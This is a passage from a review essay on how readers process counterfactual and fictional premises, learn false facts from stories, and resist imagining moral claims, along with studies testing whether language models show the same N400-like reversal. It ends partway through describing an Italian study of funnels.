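In *If the real world were irrelevant, so to speak*, Nieuwland and Martin (2012) thought that the premise "If cats were vegetarians" clearly rules out fish but doesn't make carrots a likely meal. A premise such as "If cats enjoyed eating root vegetables" would. On a five-point plausibility scale, people had rated the sentences that fitted the counterfactual premise at 3.6 and those that fitted the real world at 4.6. Readers might have slowed down at "carrots" because carrots seemed a slightly odd food even for a vegetarian cat.

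To avoid this problem, they wrote Spanish sentences about well-known historical events. One began with the premise that NASA had not developed its Apollo Project, then named the first country that would have landed on the moon. The matching real-world sentence began with the premise that NASA had developed the project. People asked to complete the sentences supplied "Russia" and its equivalents in 68% of cases after the counterfactual premises, and "America" and its equivalents in 65% after the real-world ones. Another 24 students judged the sentences with these endings almost equally true (5.62 out of 7 for the counterfactual sentences and 5.50 for the real-world ones).

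Words that made a sentence false produced a larger N400 than words that made it true, by about 1.8 microvolts between 300 and 400 milliseconds in the EEG of 27 readers. "America" was easier to process than "Russia" after "because" and harder after "if", and the size of the effect did not differ detectably between the "because" and "if" sentences. Association can't explain this result, because "America" has stronger links than "Russia" to NASA, Apollo and the moon landing, yet it was harder to process when the premise made it false.

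The result rules out that readers first reacted as if the premise weren't there, but it is weaker evidence against partial interference. The margin of error on the difference between the two kinds of sentence was probably between one and two microvolts, which is not much smaller than the effect itself. This estimate is based on the published spread of the effect and assumes that readers' two effects were at most moderately correlated.

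Nieuwland and Martin also point out that readers need real-world knowledge to understand the counterfactual sentence. Only someone who knows about the Space Race can work out that Russia would probably have come first. So a premise can override one piece of knowledge while readers still use related knowledge.

### Dogs with gills

Alternative history may be unusually easy to imagine, because readers already know who came second. Nieuwland (2013), in *If a lion could speak*, therefore tested premises that could never be true. Without any premise, the last word of "Dobermans would breathe under water" produced an N400 1.89 microvolts larger than the same word in a sentence about tuna. When a new group of 18 readers saw the sentence with its premise, "If dogs had gills, Dobermans would breathe under water", the difference was no longer detectable. In both the dog and the fish sentences, "poison"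 produced a larger N400 than "water", by 3.4 microvolts on average.

Because this effect is much larger than the one in the moon study, the lack of a difference between real and unreal sentences is more convincing. The same rough method gives a margin of error between 0.9 and 1.6 microvolts, less than half the effect. The direct comparison between readers who saw the premise and readers who didn't is less certain, because it was significant only at the front of the head and was not significant when Nieuwland included all electrodes.

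The gills study also has a weakness that the moon study doesn't: gills are associated with water, whichever animal has them. A reader could therefore find "water" easier than "poison" without reasoning about dogs. Nieuwland responds that, by a computer measure of word similarity, "water" and its equivalents were closer to the fish sentences than to the dog sentences, so "water" should have been easier after fish if association drove the result. But the two similarity scores were close (0.18 and 0.15), and in both kinds of sentence the true words scored higher than the false ones. The moon study is the better test of whether a premise can override a competing fact, while the gills study adds that the premise needn't be physically possible.

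### Why the results differ

The choice of measure is unlikely to explain why studies disagree about whether readers have early trouble with vegetarian cats, even though the evidence for it comes from eye movements and the evidence against it from the N400. In 2008, Ferguson, Sanford and Leuthold used both methods with cats that were "not carnivores". As Nieuwland notes, first-pass reading times and the N400 both showed early disruption.

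The type of premise explains little more. Nieuwland and Martin suggested that historical alternatives might be easier because the relevant facts are already in memory. But readers have no stored facts about dogs with gills, and sentences about them caused no detectable extra difficulty either.

The time readers have to think about the context may affect whether it overrides world knowledge. The students who read about vegetarian cats took a little over a second to get from the start of the second sentence to the word "carrots". In the moon study, the premise stayed on the screen for four seconds, and the following words appeared one every 600 milliseconds. Readers had more than five seconds after the premise disappeared to work out who would have reached the moon. Nieuwland defends this slow display on the grounds that it produces N400 effects similar to those for speech. That is a good reason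 to trust the measure, but it doesn't show that readers at their normal pace would have worked out the answer in time. Slow presentation also isn't enough by itself, because readers in the Venice study saw words at the same rate and context still didn't fully override world knowledge.

The clearest pattern is that readers' early difficulty with a word depends on how well the context supports that particular word. Another experiment that found early difficulty, by Warren, McConnell and Rayner (2008), also fits this pattern. Participants read about Harry Potter practising spells on food and then using a book to teach some tough bread. Nieuwland reports that they looked longer at "bread" there than in a sentence where Harry heats it in a microwave.

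| Study | Support for the unusual continuation | Support for the ordinary continuation | Early trouble with the unusual one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren, McConnell and Rayner | 7% of completions | 32% of completions | yes |
| Hald and colleagues | 58% of completions | 85% of completions | yes, but reduced |
| Ferguson and Sanford | plausibility 3.6 out of 5 | plausibility 4.6 out of 5 | yes |
| Nieuwland and Martin | 68% of completions | 65% of completions | none detected |
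| Nieuwland | 65% of completions | 69% of completions | none detected |

Early difficulty appears when the unusual continuation had less support than the ordinary one, but not when researchers had matched the two for support. The five studies differ in too many other ways to establish the cause, but Nieuwland found some evidence within a single experiment. The gills items were split into two sets by predictability. People supplied the expected word 83% of the time in one set and 49% in the other. The less predictable words produced larger N400s, and the increase was the same in real and unreal sentences. Even when a word was only moderately predictable, its being impossible caused no additional difficulty.

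This only partly settles the dispute in favour of context. Researchers who match the sentences have to discard those in which people fail to supply the unusual word, and people may fail to supply it because they can't stop thinking of the real world. In the Venice study, 28% of completions still followed real-world knowledge after the cyclist context. Matched sentences show that readers have no detectable extra difficulty with the unusual word once they fully expect it, but these experiments don't measure how often ordinary texts lead readers to expect such a word that fully.

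### What a premise leaves in place

Philosophers such as David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker hold that people should evaluate a counterfactual by imagining a world as much like ours as the premise allows. If readers do something similar, they should still notice anomalies that the premise doesn't explain. For example, readers told to suppose that cats are vegetarian should still find it odd if a cat flies.

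Ferguson and Jayes (2018), in *Plausibility and perspective influence the processing of counterfactual narratives*, tested this with sentences about what would have happened if Emily had used a balloon, a hook or a trap to catch a mouse. Emily used none of these things, but readers reacted to the balloon and the hook much as readers in earlier experiments had reacted to similar oddities in plain statements. These readers still used what they knew about catching mice, even though the event was marked as imaginary.

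Longer stories don't seem to remove this limit. In experiments at the University of New Hampshire, people read long fantasy stories that gave plenty of support for impossible events. A violation of real-world knowledge that was unrelated to the story's fantasy still disrupted their comprehension.

Some counterfactuals require readers to infer what really happened. "If it had rained this morning, Susan would have rushed to work" implies that it didn't rain and that she didn't rush. Ferguson (2012), in *Eye movements reveal rapid concurrent access to factual and counterfactual interpretations*, tracked people's eyes as they read sentences like this one, each followed by a sentence about what had really happened. Readers quickly inferred the implied facts. But they showed some early disruption even when the second sentence agreed with those facts, as if the imagined version of events were still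 available and competing with the real one. Fairy tales don't involve this comparison with reality, so the result may not extend to fiction in general.

People also differ in how they process counterfactuals. Researchers at the University of La Laguna in Tenerife played listeners sentences such as "if there had been oranges then there would have been pears" while they looked at pictures. Some listeners looked at both the picture with the fruit and the one showing there was none, while others looked only at the fruit. *Pragmatic skills predict online counterfactual comprehension* (Kulakova and Nieuwland, 2016) reports an EEG experiment in which people's N400 responses to counterfactuals varied with their pragmatic skills, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Averaging results over a group can hide such differences.

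### When the competing knowledge is itself fiction

Knowledge that competes with a premise can also be about a fictional world. Readers of the Harry Potter books know that Harry flies on a broom. Ferguson, Black and Williams (2019), in *Distinguishing reality from fantasy in adults with autism spectrum disorder*, asked people to imagine that he had lost his magic powers, so he would use the broom to sweep. In another experiment, the premise changed the real world instead, so that margarine contained detergent and Mum could use it in her washing.

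Readers reacted to anomalies immediately in the margarine texts, but only in the words after the critical one in the Harry Potter texts. Their knowledge of the books may have delayed the reaction because it conflicted with the premise. The premise matched the real world, where people use brooms to sweep, and differed only from the books, where characters fly on them. The delay could also be due to the different sentences used in the two experiments. Adults with autism showed the same pattern as adults without it, although researchers had suspected that they might find it harder to separate reality from fantasy.

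These experiments show that context can override even a well-known fact when readers first encounter a word. This happens most reliably when the premise makes that particular word likely rather than merely possible. With weaker support, readers have brief trouble with the word but usually accommodate it within the next phrase. More time to think through the premise probably makes the word easier to accept, and strong knowledge of a conflicting version of events probably makes it harder, but these studies didn't vary either factor separately from the support the context gives. Readers appear to keep using real-world knowledge throughout for anything the premise doesn't change.

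## What do readers carry out of a story, and what will they not imagine?

Readers sometimes carry a false claim out of a story and later give it as an answer about the real world. They also refuse some premises while they are still reading, which philosophers call imaginative resistance. They will accept a singing peanut, but many won't accept a narrator's claim that a cruel act was right. Psychologists have run many experiments on what people carry out of stories, while experiments on imaginative resistance are newer and fewer.

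### False facts that outlast the story

Fiction mixes invention with fact, so people can learn real geography or history from a novel. But novelists rarely mark which details they made up, and readers can come to believe those too.

In *The Representation of Fictional Information*, Gerrig and Prentice (1991) put false claims into short stories. A character might mention, as if it were common knowledge, that most forms of mental illness are contagious. When readers later judged such claims, they took longer than expected to reject the ones they had met in a story. In a second experiment, there were signs that readers also kept what they had read in the stories partly separate from the rest of their knowledge. Gerrig and Prentice concluded that people store fictional information in a "hybrid" form.

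Readers who are slow to reject a false claim still reject it. In *Believing Things That Are not True*, Marsh and Yang (2017) describe similar delays with a fact that almost everyone knows. Readers of a story suggesting that George Washington had turned down the presidency were slower to confirm that he became the first president. Slowing readers down in this way is a much smaller effect than changing what they believe.

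In Marsh, Meade and Roediger's *Learning Facts From Fiction* (2003), subjects read a series of short stories and, after a short delay, answered general-knowledge questions. In experiments of this kind, a story might say that the capital of Russia is Moscow, say that it is St Petersburg, or not mention the capital. People who have read the wrong answer give it more often than people whose story left the answer out, so ordinary ignorance can't explain all the errors. Some people even say they knew the wrong answer before they came to the laboratory.

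In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) measured the effect for broader claims. They gave 28 students a 19-page story about a kidnapping, in which the characters discuss 16 topics. Each student read true claims about half of the topics, such as that seat belts save lives, and false claims about the other half. After seven and a half minutes of puzzles, the students judged whether statements about these topics were true "in everyday life". Another 28 students read an unrelated detective story and judged the same statements. A third group read the kidnapping story with a pencil and instructions to correct any factual errors.

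| What the story contained | Wrong judgements, ordinary reading | Wrong judgements, correcting errors |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | 29.4% | 18.5% |
| True claim | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Nothing on the topic | 14.5% | – |

Reading a false claim doubled the rate of wrong judgements, while reading a true one made no difference. The students already had relevant knowledge, since a separate group asked to choose between the true and false versions picked the true one 92% of the time on average.

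Part of the effect may have come from argument. The characters gave reasons for their claims, such as that a seat belt could trap someone in a car, and those reasons could persuade readers of a newspaper column too. The trivia experiments avoid this problem because readers pick up errors, such as that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia, without any argument for them.

Readers can pick up errors from a story even when they knew the right answer beforehand. Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, asked people general-knowledge questions two weeks before giving them stories with errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". Marsh and Yang report that some people who had correctly named the Pacific as the largest ocean switched to the Atlantic after reading. In a later study, people made the same kind of switch even after answering correctly ten minutes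 before reading.

These people may still know the correct fact. On a quiz, people give the answer that comes to mind, and someone who writes "Atlantic" might agree at once that it should have been "Pacific". The true-or-false task is closer to a test of belief, since people see the claim and judge whether it is true in everyday life. But Rapp and colleagues tested their students within minutes of reading, so a wrong answer on that task could still be a passing confusion.

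Readers may become more likely to believe a story's false claims as time passes, because people tend to forget where they learned something sooner than they forget the thing itself. Marsh and Yang cite an example from the Second World War, when a propaganda film affected American soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. A reader who remembers the false claim that death caps are harmless, but forgets that a novelist made it up, has lost the best reason to doubt it. However, people also repeat a story's errors when they still remember reading them there.

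### Why warnings do so little

*Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006) found that students relied on stories just as much when they were warned that the stories contained errors. To test whether readers were too busy following the text to catch mistakes, Marsh and Fazio then warned everyone and rewrote some of the stories at an eleven-year-old's reading level, but this didn't help either. Readers repeated fewer errors only when they had to press a key each time they noticed one, and they still repeated some. Dreyer (2013) reports that readers went on to repeat 5% of the errors they had acknowledged while reading.

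According to Rapp and colleagues, *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors* (Eslick, Fazio and Marsh, 2011) found that readers sometimes used a story's false information more after the experimenters had clearly identified it as false.

Yet specific warnings worked well for history films. In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning*, Butler, Zaromb and colleagues (2009) had people study accurate texts and watch film clips that contradicted parts of those texts, then tested their memory for the texts a week later. A general reminder that films can be inaccurate made no difference, but a warning about the particular inaccuracy completely removed the misleading effect, according to WashU's *Historical movies help students learn*. One likely reason for the different outcomes is that the film viewers had also read the correct version, whereas marking a phrase as suspicious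 draws attention to the wrong answer and leaves the reader to supply the right one.

The readers with pencils had to do this, and correcting the text cut the difference between false and true claims from about 15 percentage points to 4. This result is less certain than it looks, because the change was significant when Rapp and colleagues analysed the data by item but not by participant. The students edited only about four of the eight false claims. They later misjudged 11% of the claims they had edited and 26% of those they had missed, but people are most likely to correct the claims they know most about, and would probably have got those right anyway. Rapp and colleagues then ran a direct comparison with 96 students, using a version of the story without the supporting arguments. They conclude from the whole series that correcting errors while reading substantially reduces later mistakes.

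### Do readers believe first and check later?

In 1991 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people can't understand a statement without at first accepting it. Rejecting it is a second step that takes effort and may never happen. Gilbert took the idea from Spinoza, whereas Descartes had held that people first understand a statement without taking a view, then decide whether it is true.

Gilbert's theory holds that people accept everything at first, so it predicts that distracting them will make them remember false statements as true but not true statements as false. Gilbert and colleagues tested this with fictional crime reports in which true statements appeared in black and false ones in red. When another task interrupted them, readers playing the role of judge recommended longer prison terms after reading false statements that made the crime worse, such as that the robber had a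 gun. The false statements therefore affected readers' decisions as well as their memory.

Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, object that Gilbert's readers had nothing to check the statements against. They could not know whether an imaginary robber had a gun or, in another of the experiments, whether a statement about an imaginary animal called a glark was true. The only sign that a statement was false was the experimenters' label, which a distracted person can easily miss.

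They therefore repeated the glark experiment with statements about real things. Thirty-six psychology students read 96 assertions, each followed by the word "true" or "false". On half of the trials, a tone sounded while the label was on the screen, and the student had to press a key. Some assertions were about things everyone knows, such as whether soft soap is edible, and others were about things few people are sure of, such as whether toothpaste contains sulphur. The students later answered questions about the assertions under time pressure.

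As Gilbert would predict, distraction lowered the students' accuracy from 55% to 45% on false assertions they knew little about. On assertions they could recognise as false, accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, which was not quite significant. Distraction had no detectable effect on accuracy for true assertions, whether the students knew much or little about them. Richter and colleagues conclude that people with relevant knowledge reject falsehoods quickly and with little effort.

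The four-point fall narrowly missed significance, so it is not good evidence that distraction has no effect. Knowledge, truth and learning condition did interact significantly, but that analysis also included assertions the students had never studied, so it doesn't directly test whether distraction did less harm where knowledge was strong. The students may also have answered the soap question from general knowledge at the end, whatever they had done while reading. But a tighter time limit reduced their accuracy less on familiar assertions they had studied than on equally familiar ones they hadn't, which suggests that they had done some of the checking earlier.

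Their later experiments give more convincing evidence that checking is automatic. Participants judged only whether words were spelled correctly, but the words formed simple assertions, and the truth of those assertions affected performance. People had more trouble answering "yes" to a correctly spelled word when the assertion was false, and more trouble answering "no" when it was true. This fits the brain responses to white Dutch trains, which also appear without any instruction to look for falsehoods.

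Readers can leave a story thinking that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, which is odd if people check what they read so readily. Marsh and Fazio conclude that readers don't spontaneously check fiction for truth. Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997), in *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts*, reached a similar view after giving students a story set either at their own school or at another school. Its weak, unsupported assertions influenced students' beliefs only when the story was set at the other school. Prentice and colleagues suggest that a familiar setting prompted more thorough reading, and that readers have to construct disbelief.

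Neither theory explains all of this. On Gilbert's account, slower presentation and easier texts should give readers the chance to complete the second step. But easier texts didn't help, and in another experiment slower presentation led people to repeat more story errors. Gilbert could reply that readers of fiction don't bother with the second step even when they have time. Richter and colleagues say that checking protects memory when people's knowledge is certain, relevant and easy to recall. People who had named the right ocean ten minutes earlier seem to meet those conditions, but they still picked up the error from the story.

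Readers may repeat errors they noticed partly because noticing an error doesn't erase it from memory. Rapp and colleagues point out that reading "the capital of Kentucky is Louisville" leaves a memory of having read it, whether or not the reader believed it. A later question about Kentucky can bring back that recent memory before the older, correct one, Frankfort. This would explain why drawing attention to errors sometimes backfires, as does presenting the text slowly, since both give the reader longer to memorise the wrong answer.

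In fiction, the standards for checking a claim can also conflict. Richter, Münchow and Abendroth (2019) describe checking as comparing a claim with both the reader's background knowledge and the situation model built from the text. The two usually agree in a factual report, but in a story about vegetarian cats, "fish" as the cats' food fits background knowledge and contradicts the situation model. A reader who notices that a claim is false in reality may reasonably accept it as part of the story and have no reason to correct it.

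The errors that people repeat also tend to be near misses, such as one ocean or inventor in place of another. Marsh and Yang note that people tolerate errors less as they become more blatant. Probably no one left the peanut experiment believing that peanuts sing. A novelist's claim that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat is much more like the errors that people do repeat.

### Why readers balk when a story calls cruelty right

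David Hume remarked in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that readers easily forgive old poems for mistaken theories about the world, but not for approving of vicious conduct. He wrote of such approval, "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments." Kendall Walton returned to the problem in *Morals in Fiction and Fictional Morality* (1994), with the example of a narrator who says that Giselda was right to kill her baby, because it was a girl. Readers tend to conclude that the narrator is wrong, although they would have accepted it as a fact of the story if the narrator had said that the baby could fly.

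Tamar Gendler gave the problem its usual name in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance* (2000). Readers resist the claim that Giselda was right to kill the baby merely because the baby was a girl, but they can easily imagine a society that approves of killing girls, or a narrator who does. They can also imagine extra facts that might excuse Giselda, such as a reliable prophecy that the child would destroy the world.

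Such resistance could mean that the claim isn't true in the story, that readers can't imagine it, or that they refuse to. An argument for one of these explanations may not support the others.

Brian Weatherson's *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* (2004) offers an explanation of why the claim isn't true in the story. Some facts depend on others, so an author who has settled the underlying facts can't freely choose the rest. Once the author has established what Giselda did and why, they have also settled whether she was right. Stephen Yablo has an example with no moral content. A character picks up a five-fingered maple leaf and the text calls it an oval, but the leaf in the story still isn't oval. If the two cases work the same way, the problem doesn't come from morality.

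Whether readers *can* imagine the claim is a separate question from whether it is true in the story. Perhaps they can only repeat the words, because they have no idea what it would be like for Giselda to be right. Gendler answers with a story in which God decrees that twelve is no longer the sum of two primes, although five and seven still make twelve. Readers follow it without much trouble, so impossibility alone doesn't seem to prevent imagining. But they could easily do so by imagining only that everyone in the story believes the decree, and critics doubt that they imagine anything more.

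Gendler argued in 2000 that readers are unwilling, rather than unable, to imagine that the killing is right. An author who calls it right seems to be recommending that view for the real world, and readers refuse to accept it. This is a sensible precaution, since the experiments on false facts show that readers carry claims out of stories without meaning to. But unwillingness can't be the whole explanation, because nobody resists the oval leaf for fear of coming to believe that maple leaves are oval. In 2006 Gendler accepted that the classic examples involve inability as well as unwillingness.

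### Experiments on imaginative resistance

Philosophers at first relied on their own reactions to very short examples. Shen-yi Liao, Nina Strohminger and Chandra Sripada tested other people's reactions in *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance* (2014). They found that genre matters, as readers were more willing to accept that a sacrificial killing was right in a story presented as an Aztec myth than in one presented as a police procedural.

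This counts against the idea that readers resist a moral claim equally wherever it appears, but it doesn't show that readers of the myth accepted a different morality. In a myth, the gods may really exist and the harvest may depend on the sacrifice. Readers could be applying their ordinary moral views to unusual facts, just as they could excuse Giselda if they believed the prophecy. Weatherson's explanation would then be consistent with the result, because the facts that determine what is right would have changed too.

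People also differ in how strongly they resist imagining parts of a story. Jessica Black and Jennifer Barnes developed a questionnaire to measure this resistance (*Measuring the unimaginable*, 2017). In later work they found that people's real-world moral beliefs interfere with imagining stories that contradict those beliefs. A philosopher's report that "we" can't imagine something may therefore be true of only some readers. Because the questionnaire relies on what people say about themselves, it can't cleanly separate those who are unable to imagine a story from those who are unwilling. A person who finds a story repellent may describe it as impossible to imagine.

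Hanna Kim, Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart question whether moral claims are special. In *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance* (2018), they compared evaluative claims with non-evaluative ones and found that the type of claim played only a marginal role in imaginative resistance. More mundane features of their content mattered more. The traditional examples pair a harmless marvel, such as a flying baby, with an infanticide, and the two differ in much more than whether the claim is moral. Readers probably resist some claims in fiction, but it is much less certain that they have a separate kind of resistance for moral ones.

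People in all of these studies judged stories, but researchers did not observe their behaviour afterwards, so the results cannot show whether accepting a moral claim in fiction changes what people do. Someone who agrees that a sacrifice was right in an Aztec myth has not said that it would be right in reality, and could still refuse to harm anyone. Someone who rejects a narrator's praise of cruelty may also still act cruelly.

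## Do language models show the same reversal, and what does that prove?

Listeners may have found "in love" easier to process than "salted" because their situation model included a peanut with feelings. A simpler explanation is priming, the tendency of words to make related words easier to process. Words in the story such as "dancing", "smile" and "crazy" might make "in love" easier even for a listener who had lost track of who loved whom. Language models can help test whether priming is enough, because they learn only from text.

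### Reduction and reversal

In *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023) gave six Dutch language models the 60 original stories. They measured the surprisal of the critical word after the full story and again after only the start of its own sentence ("The peanut was"). The sentence-only condition, which the human experiment lacked, allowed them to distinguish a reduction, in which the story weakens the model's initial preference for the ordinary word, from a full reversal, in which the impossible word becomes less surprising than the ordinary one.

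Invented figures for the peanut story illustrate the difference. Dutch has a single word for "in love", *verliefd*, so each ending needs only one probability.

| Context | P("salted") | Surprisal | P("in love") | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone | 1/256 | 8 bits | 1/16,384 | 14 bits |
| After the story, reduction only | 1/512 | 9 bits | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| After the story, full reversal | 1/4,096 | 12 bits | 1/32 | 5 bits |

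In the second row, the story makes "in love" 16 times more probable, but "salted" is still twice as probable as "in love". In the third row, "in love" is 128 times as probable as "salted". People who heard the peanut story showed a reversal, so a model has to produce the pattern in the third row to match them.

All six models showed a reduction (p < .001 for each), but only the two GPT-2 models showed a significant reversal. In the table below, t measures a difference relative to its uncertainty. It is positive when the impossible word was less surprising than the ordinary word and negative when it was more surprising.

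| Model | t, sentence alone | t, full story | p, full story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | −9.91 | 6.11 | < .001 |
| GPT-2 Large | −10.1 | 5.65 | < .001 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | −10.3 | −0.77 | 1.000 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | −9.62 | 0.47 | 1.000 |
| BERTje | −5.99 | 0.79 | 1.000 |
| RobBERT | −7.67 | 2.32 | .120 |

It is unclear why only the GPT-2 models reversed. Size doesn't explain it, because GPT-Neo 1.3B is larger than either. The main analysis left out critical words that a model splits into several tokens, but including them gave the same pattern, except that BERTje did worse. Michaelov and colleagues think it is premature to credit the GPT-2 architecture, partly because RobBERT's reversal was also significant before they corrected for the number of tests.

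### A measure that ignores word order

In a second experiment, Michaelov and colleagues used something much simpler than a language model. A word vector represents a word by the company it keeps, so that words found in similar surroundings have similar vectors. They averaged the vectors of all the words before the critical word and calculated

distance = 1 − (w · c) ÷ (|w| × |c|)

where w is the vector of the critical word and c is the average for the context. The distance is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

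An average of word vectors ignores word order, so it is the same whether the peanut loves the girl or the girl loves the peanut. Yet two of the three sets of Dutch word vectors produced the full reversal (t = 4.82 and t = 6.78, both p < .001). The third set showed a reduction but no significant reversal (p = .418). It also didn't clearly favour the ordinary word in the sentence alone (p = .237), so it may just be less sensitive.

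### Larger models and English stories

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, tested ten English models, from the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights, to a LLaMA model with 30 billion. They translated the Dutch stories and adapted them for English readers. In one, a diamond who likes to eat erasers and sing turns out to be either "foolish", which is impossible for a real diamond, or "valuable". Every model assigned a higher probability to adjectives like "foolish" than to adjectives like "valuable" after the story (p < .01), and a lower one without it. The large models assigned the impossible adjective the higher probability in over 90% of the stories.

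The models did less well on the stories that introduce an object in place of a person, such as the yacht in therapy. At the first mention, the object was much more surprising than the person. Surprisal then fell steeply for both, but most models, though not the largest, still showed a significant difference at the third mention, where listeners had shown none.

Hanna and colleagues conclude that models adapt less well than people. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because surprisal has none of the noise of an EEG recording. A difference too small to detect in 24 listeners could easily be significant in a model. But the models' improvement may come partly from copying. Transformers have attention heads that raise the probability of words that have already appeared, which would make a repeated "yacht" less surprising whatever the story said about it.

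The English stories from the Davis experiment avoid the copying problem because they use a different verb in each sentence. Hanna and colleagues ran 120 of them through language models. The final adjectives showed the same reversal as before. Verb surprisal after an object fell slightly from the first sentence to the second, while after a person it stayed level or rose. The gap between object and person was smaller in larger models but remained significant in all of them, whereas in the Davis listeners it was no longer detectable by the second sentence. This comparison is loose because those listeners did not respond to the first verb with the larger N400 that high surprisal would predict.

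Hanna and colleagues worried that whole stories offer too many shallow cues, so they also wrote 10,000 sentence openings with a single cue, such as "The chair spoke and began to". They compared each model's next-word predictions with those it made for "The chair began to" and for the same opening about a person. Adding the cue moved every model's predictions towards those for a person. For a kilt that had "commented" and started to do something, one model's top predictions included "walk" and "laugh", but for a telephone that had "sighed", the prediction was mostly "ring".

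They then changed the opening to "After it spoke, the chair began to". The predictions still shifted, but less. Some models had treated the speaking chair more like a person than like an ordinary chair, but none did with the new opening. The premise is the same in both versions, so part of the original shift probably came from "spoke" being right next to "and began to". However, the new version also calls the chair "it", which hints that the chair is a thing.

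### What later models do

The models in these two studies are small and old by current standards. *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto, 2024) tested seven later models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on the same stories. The researchers couldn't access some of the models' probabilities, so they asked each model to rate how surprising the text was on a scale from 0 to 30. The ratings for objects started high and fell as the story went on, but only the largest models stopped rating objects as more surprising than people.

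A rating of this kind differs from surprisal because a model could give a low number when it recognises a fairy tale, even if it would never have predicted the word. The ratings show that later models can report roughly the pattern people show, but they are weaker evidence than surprisal of what the models expect word by word.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, returned to the models' scores for possible next words, using Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with three or four billion weights. They used ordinary sentences, such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which should lead to a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which should lead to a thing, such as a storm. The models got both halves of a pair right 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-2 Small, the oldest and smallest model they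 tested, did as well as the newer ones. Punzo and colleagues traced the preference to components spread widely through each model, but they didn't test objects that behave like people.

Neither study measures the probabilities a recent model assigns in the peanut example. But every English model that Hanna and colleagues tested reversed its preference, including one with only 117 million weights, so today's much larger models very probably would too. The small model's result also suggests that the reversal is not a demanding test.

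### Are situation models unnecessary?

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that if word statistics are enough to produce the reversal, the reversal alone is weaker evidence for situation models than researchers had believed. They leave open the possibility that people use situation models anyway.

The word vectors support this conclusion better than the language models do. Training on text could have produced something in GPT-2 that does the same job as a situation model, even though nobody designed it to. Michaelov and colleagues allow that a language model may approximate the effects of a situation model in some unspecified way. If it does, a supporter of situation models would predict GPT-2's success. An average of word vectors can't record who loves whom, so its success shows that the reversal in these stories doesn't require such a record.

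Even if language models can show the same reversal without a model of the situation, people may still use one. The peanut stories are a poor test of whether they do, because the situation and the vocabulary both favour "in love". Similarly, someone who always predicts that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's will agree, when the weather is settled, with a forecaster who simulates the atmosphere, but this doesn't show that the simulation is unnecessary.

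The models also match people only in the direction of the effect. Neither study tested whether a model predicts which stories produce the largest N400 differences, and Michaelov and colleagues recommend comparing their measures with people's responses to individual words. Such a comparison may also find problems. When Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared three small models with the words people supply to complete sentences, the models' predictions matched people's responses less well for unlikely completions than for likely ones. The best overall correlation was only 0.45.

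### Association and message in human readers

To test whether readers do more than associate words, an experimenter has to keep the associations in a text and change what the text says. In *What makes a discourse constraining?* (2007), Otten and Van Berkum did this with 160 two-sentence stories and 36 Dutch readers. In one version of a story, a manager thinks the board of directors should assemble to discuss an issue, and then plans a "meeting" or a "session". In the other version, the manager thinks the board need not assemble, so the story still contains words associated with meetings but its message no longer suggests one. When people completed the stories, they supplied words like "meeting" 77% of the time after the first version and 18% after the second, and words like "session" 4% of the time after either version.

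"Session" produced a more negative response than "meeting" in both versions. When the message supported "meeting", the difference had the usual scalp distribution of an N400. When only the associations supported it, the difference was further forward and appeared only on the left. Otten and Van Berkum conclude that readers use the message as well as the associations. But the overall size of the effect did not differ significantly between the two versions (p = .22), so their conclusion depends on where it appeared on the scalp.

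Rabs, Delogu and colleagues (2022), in *Situational expectancy or association?*, identify two further weaknesses in Otten and Van Berkum's study. Otten and Van Berkum don't report a direct comparison of "meeting" after the two versions, which would have isolated the effect of the message. Also, only a few of their stories used a clear negation. In one that didn't, footballers either celebrate in the pub or look forward to celebrating there later, and then they all have a beer, which the second version doesn't rule out.

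Rabs and colleagues therefore stated explicitly that one event did not happen: "Instead of going to the annual fair, Kathy played a game of monopoly." Kathy then counts her money and buys either cotton candy or Boardwalk, a property in the game. Each pair of events also appeared the other way round, with Kathy going to the fair instead of playing the game, so that differences between the words themselves would cancel out. Thirty-two German readers contributed data to each of two experiments, which differed in whether the text mentioned the fair before or after the game.

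When the text mentioned both events, the wrong purchase produced a larger N400 than the right one, by 1.44 microvolts in the first experiment and 0.98 in the second. Both purchases had an associated event in the text, so readers must have used the text's meaning to tell them apart. But when the text hadn't mentioned the fair, the N400 to the wrong purchase was larger by a further 0.93 and 1.31 microvolts. Readers rated the wrong purchase as equally bad whether or not the text mentioned the fair. They had understood that Kathy wasn't at the fair, but mentioning it still made "cotton candy" easier to process.

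These figures suggest that priming could explain a large part of the peanut result. Mentioning an event that didn't happen changed the N400 by about as much as the difference between "salted" and "in love", roughly 1.1 microvolts. The experiments differ in language and in whether people read or listened, so the comparison is rough.

Another approach is to choose words that are equally related to both contexts. In *The Interaction of Bayesian Pragmatics and Lexical Semantics in Linguistic Interpretation* (2017), Werning and Cosentino tested 22 Italian speakers with stories about objects such as a funnel. In one context, Clare wants the funnel for a chemistry experiment. In the other, she glues it to the wall with the narrow end pointing outwards. She then uses it either to "pour" water or to "hang" her coat.

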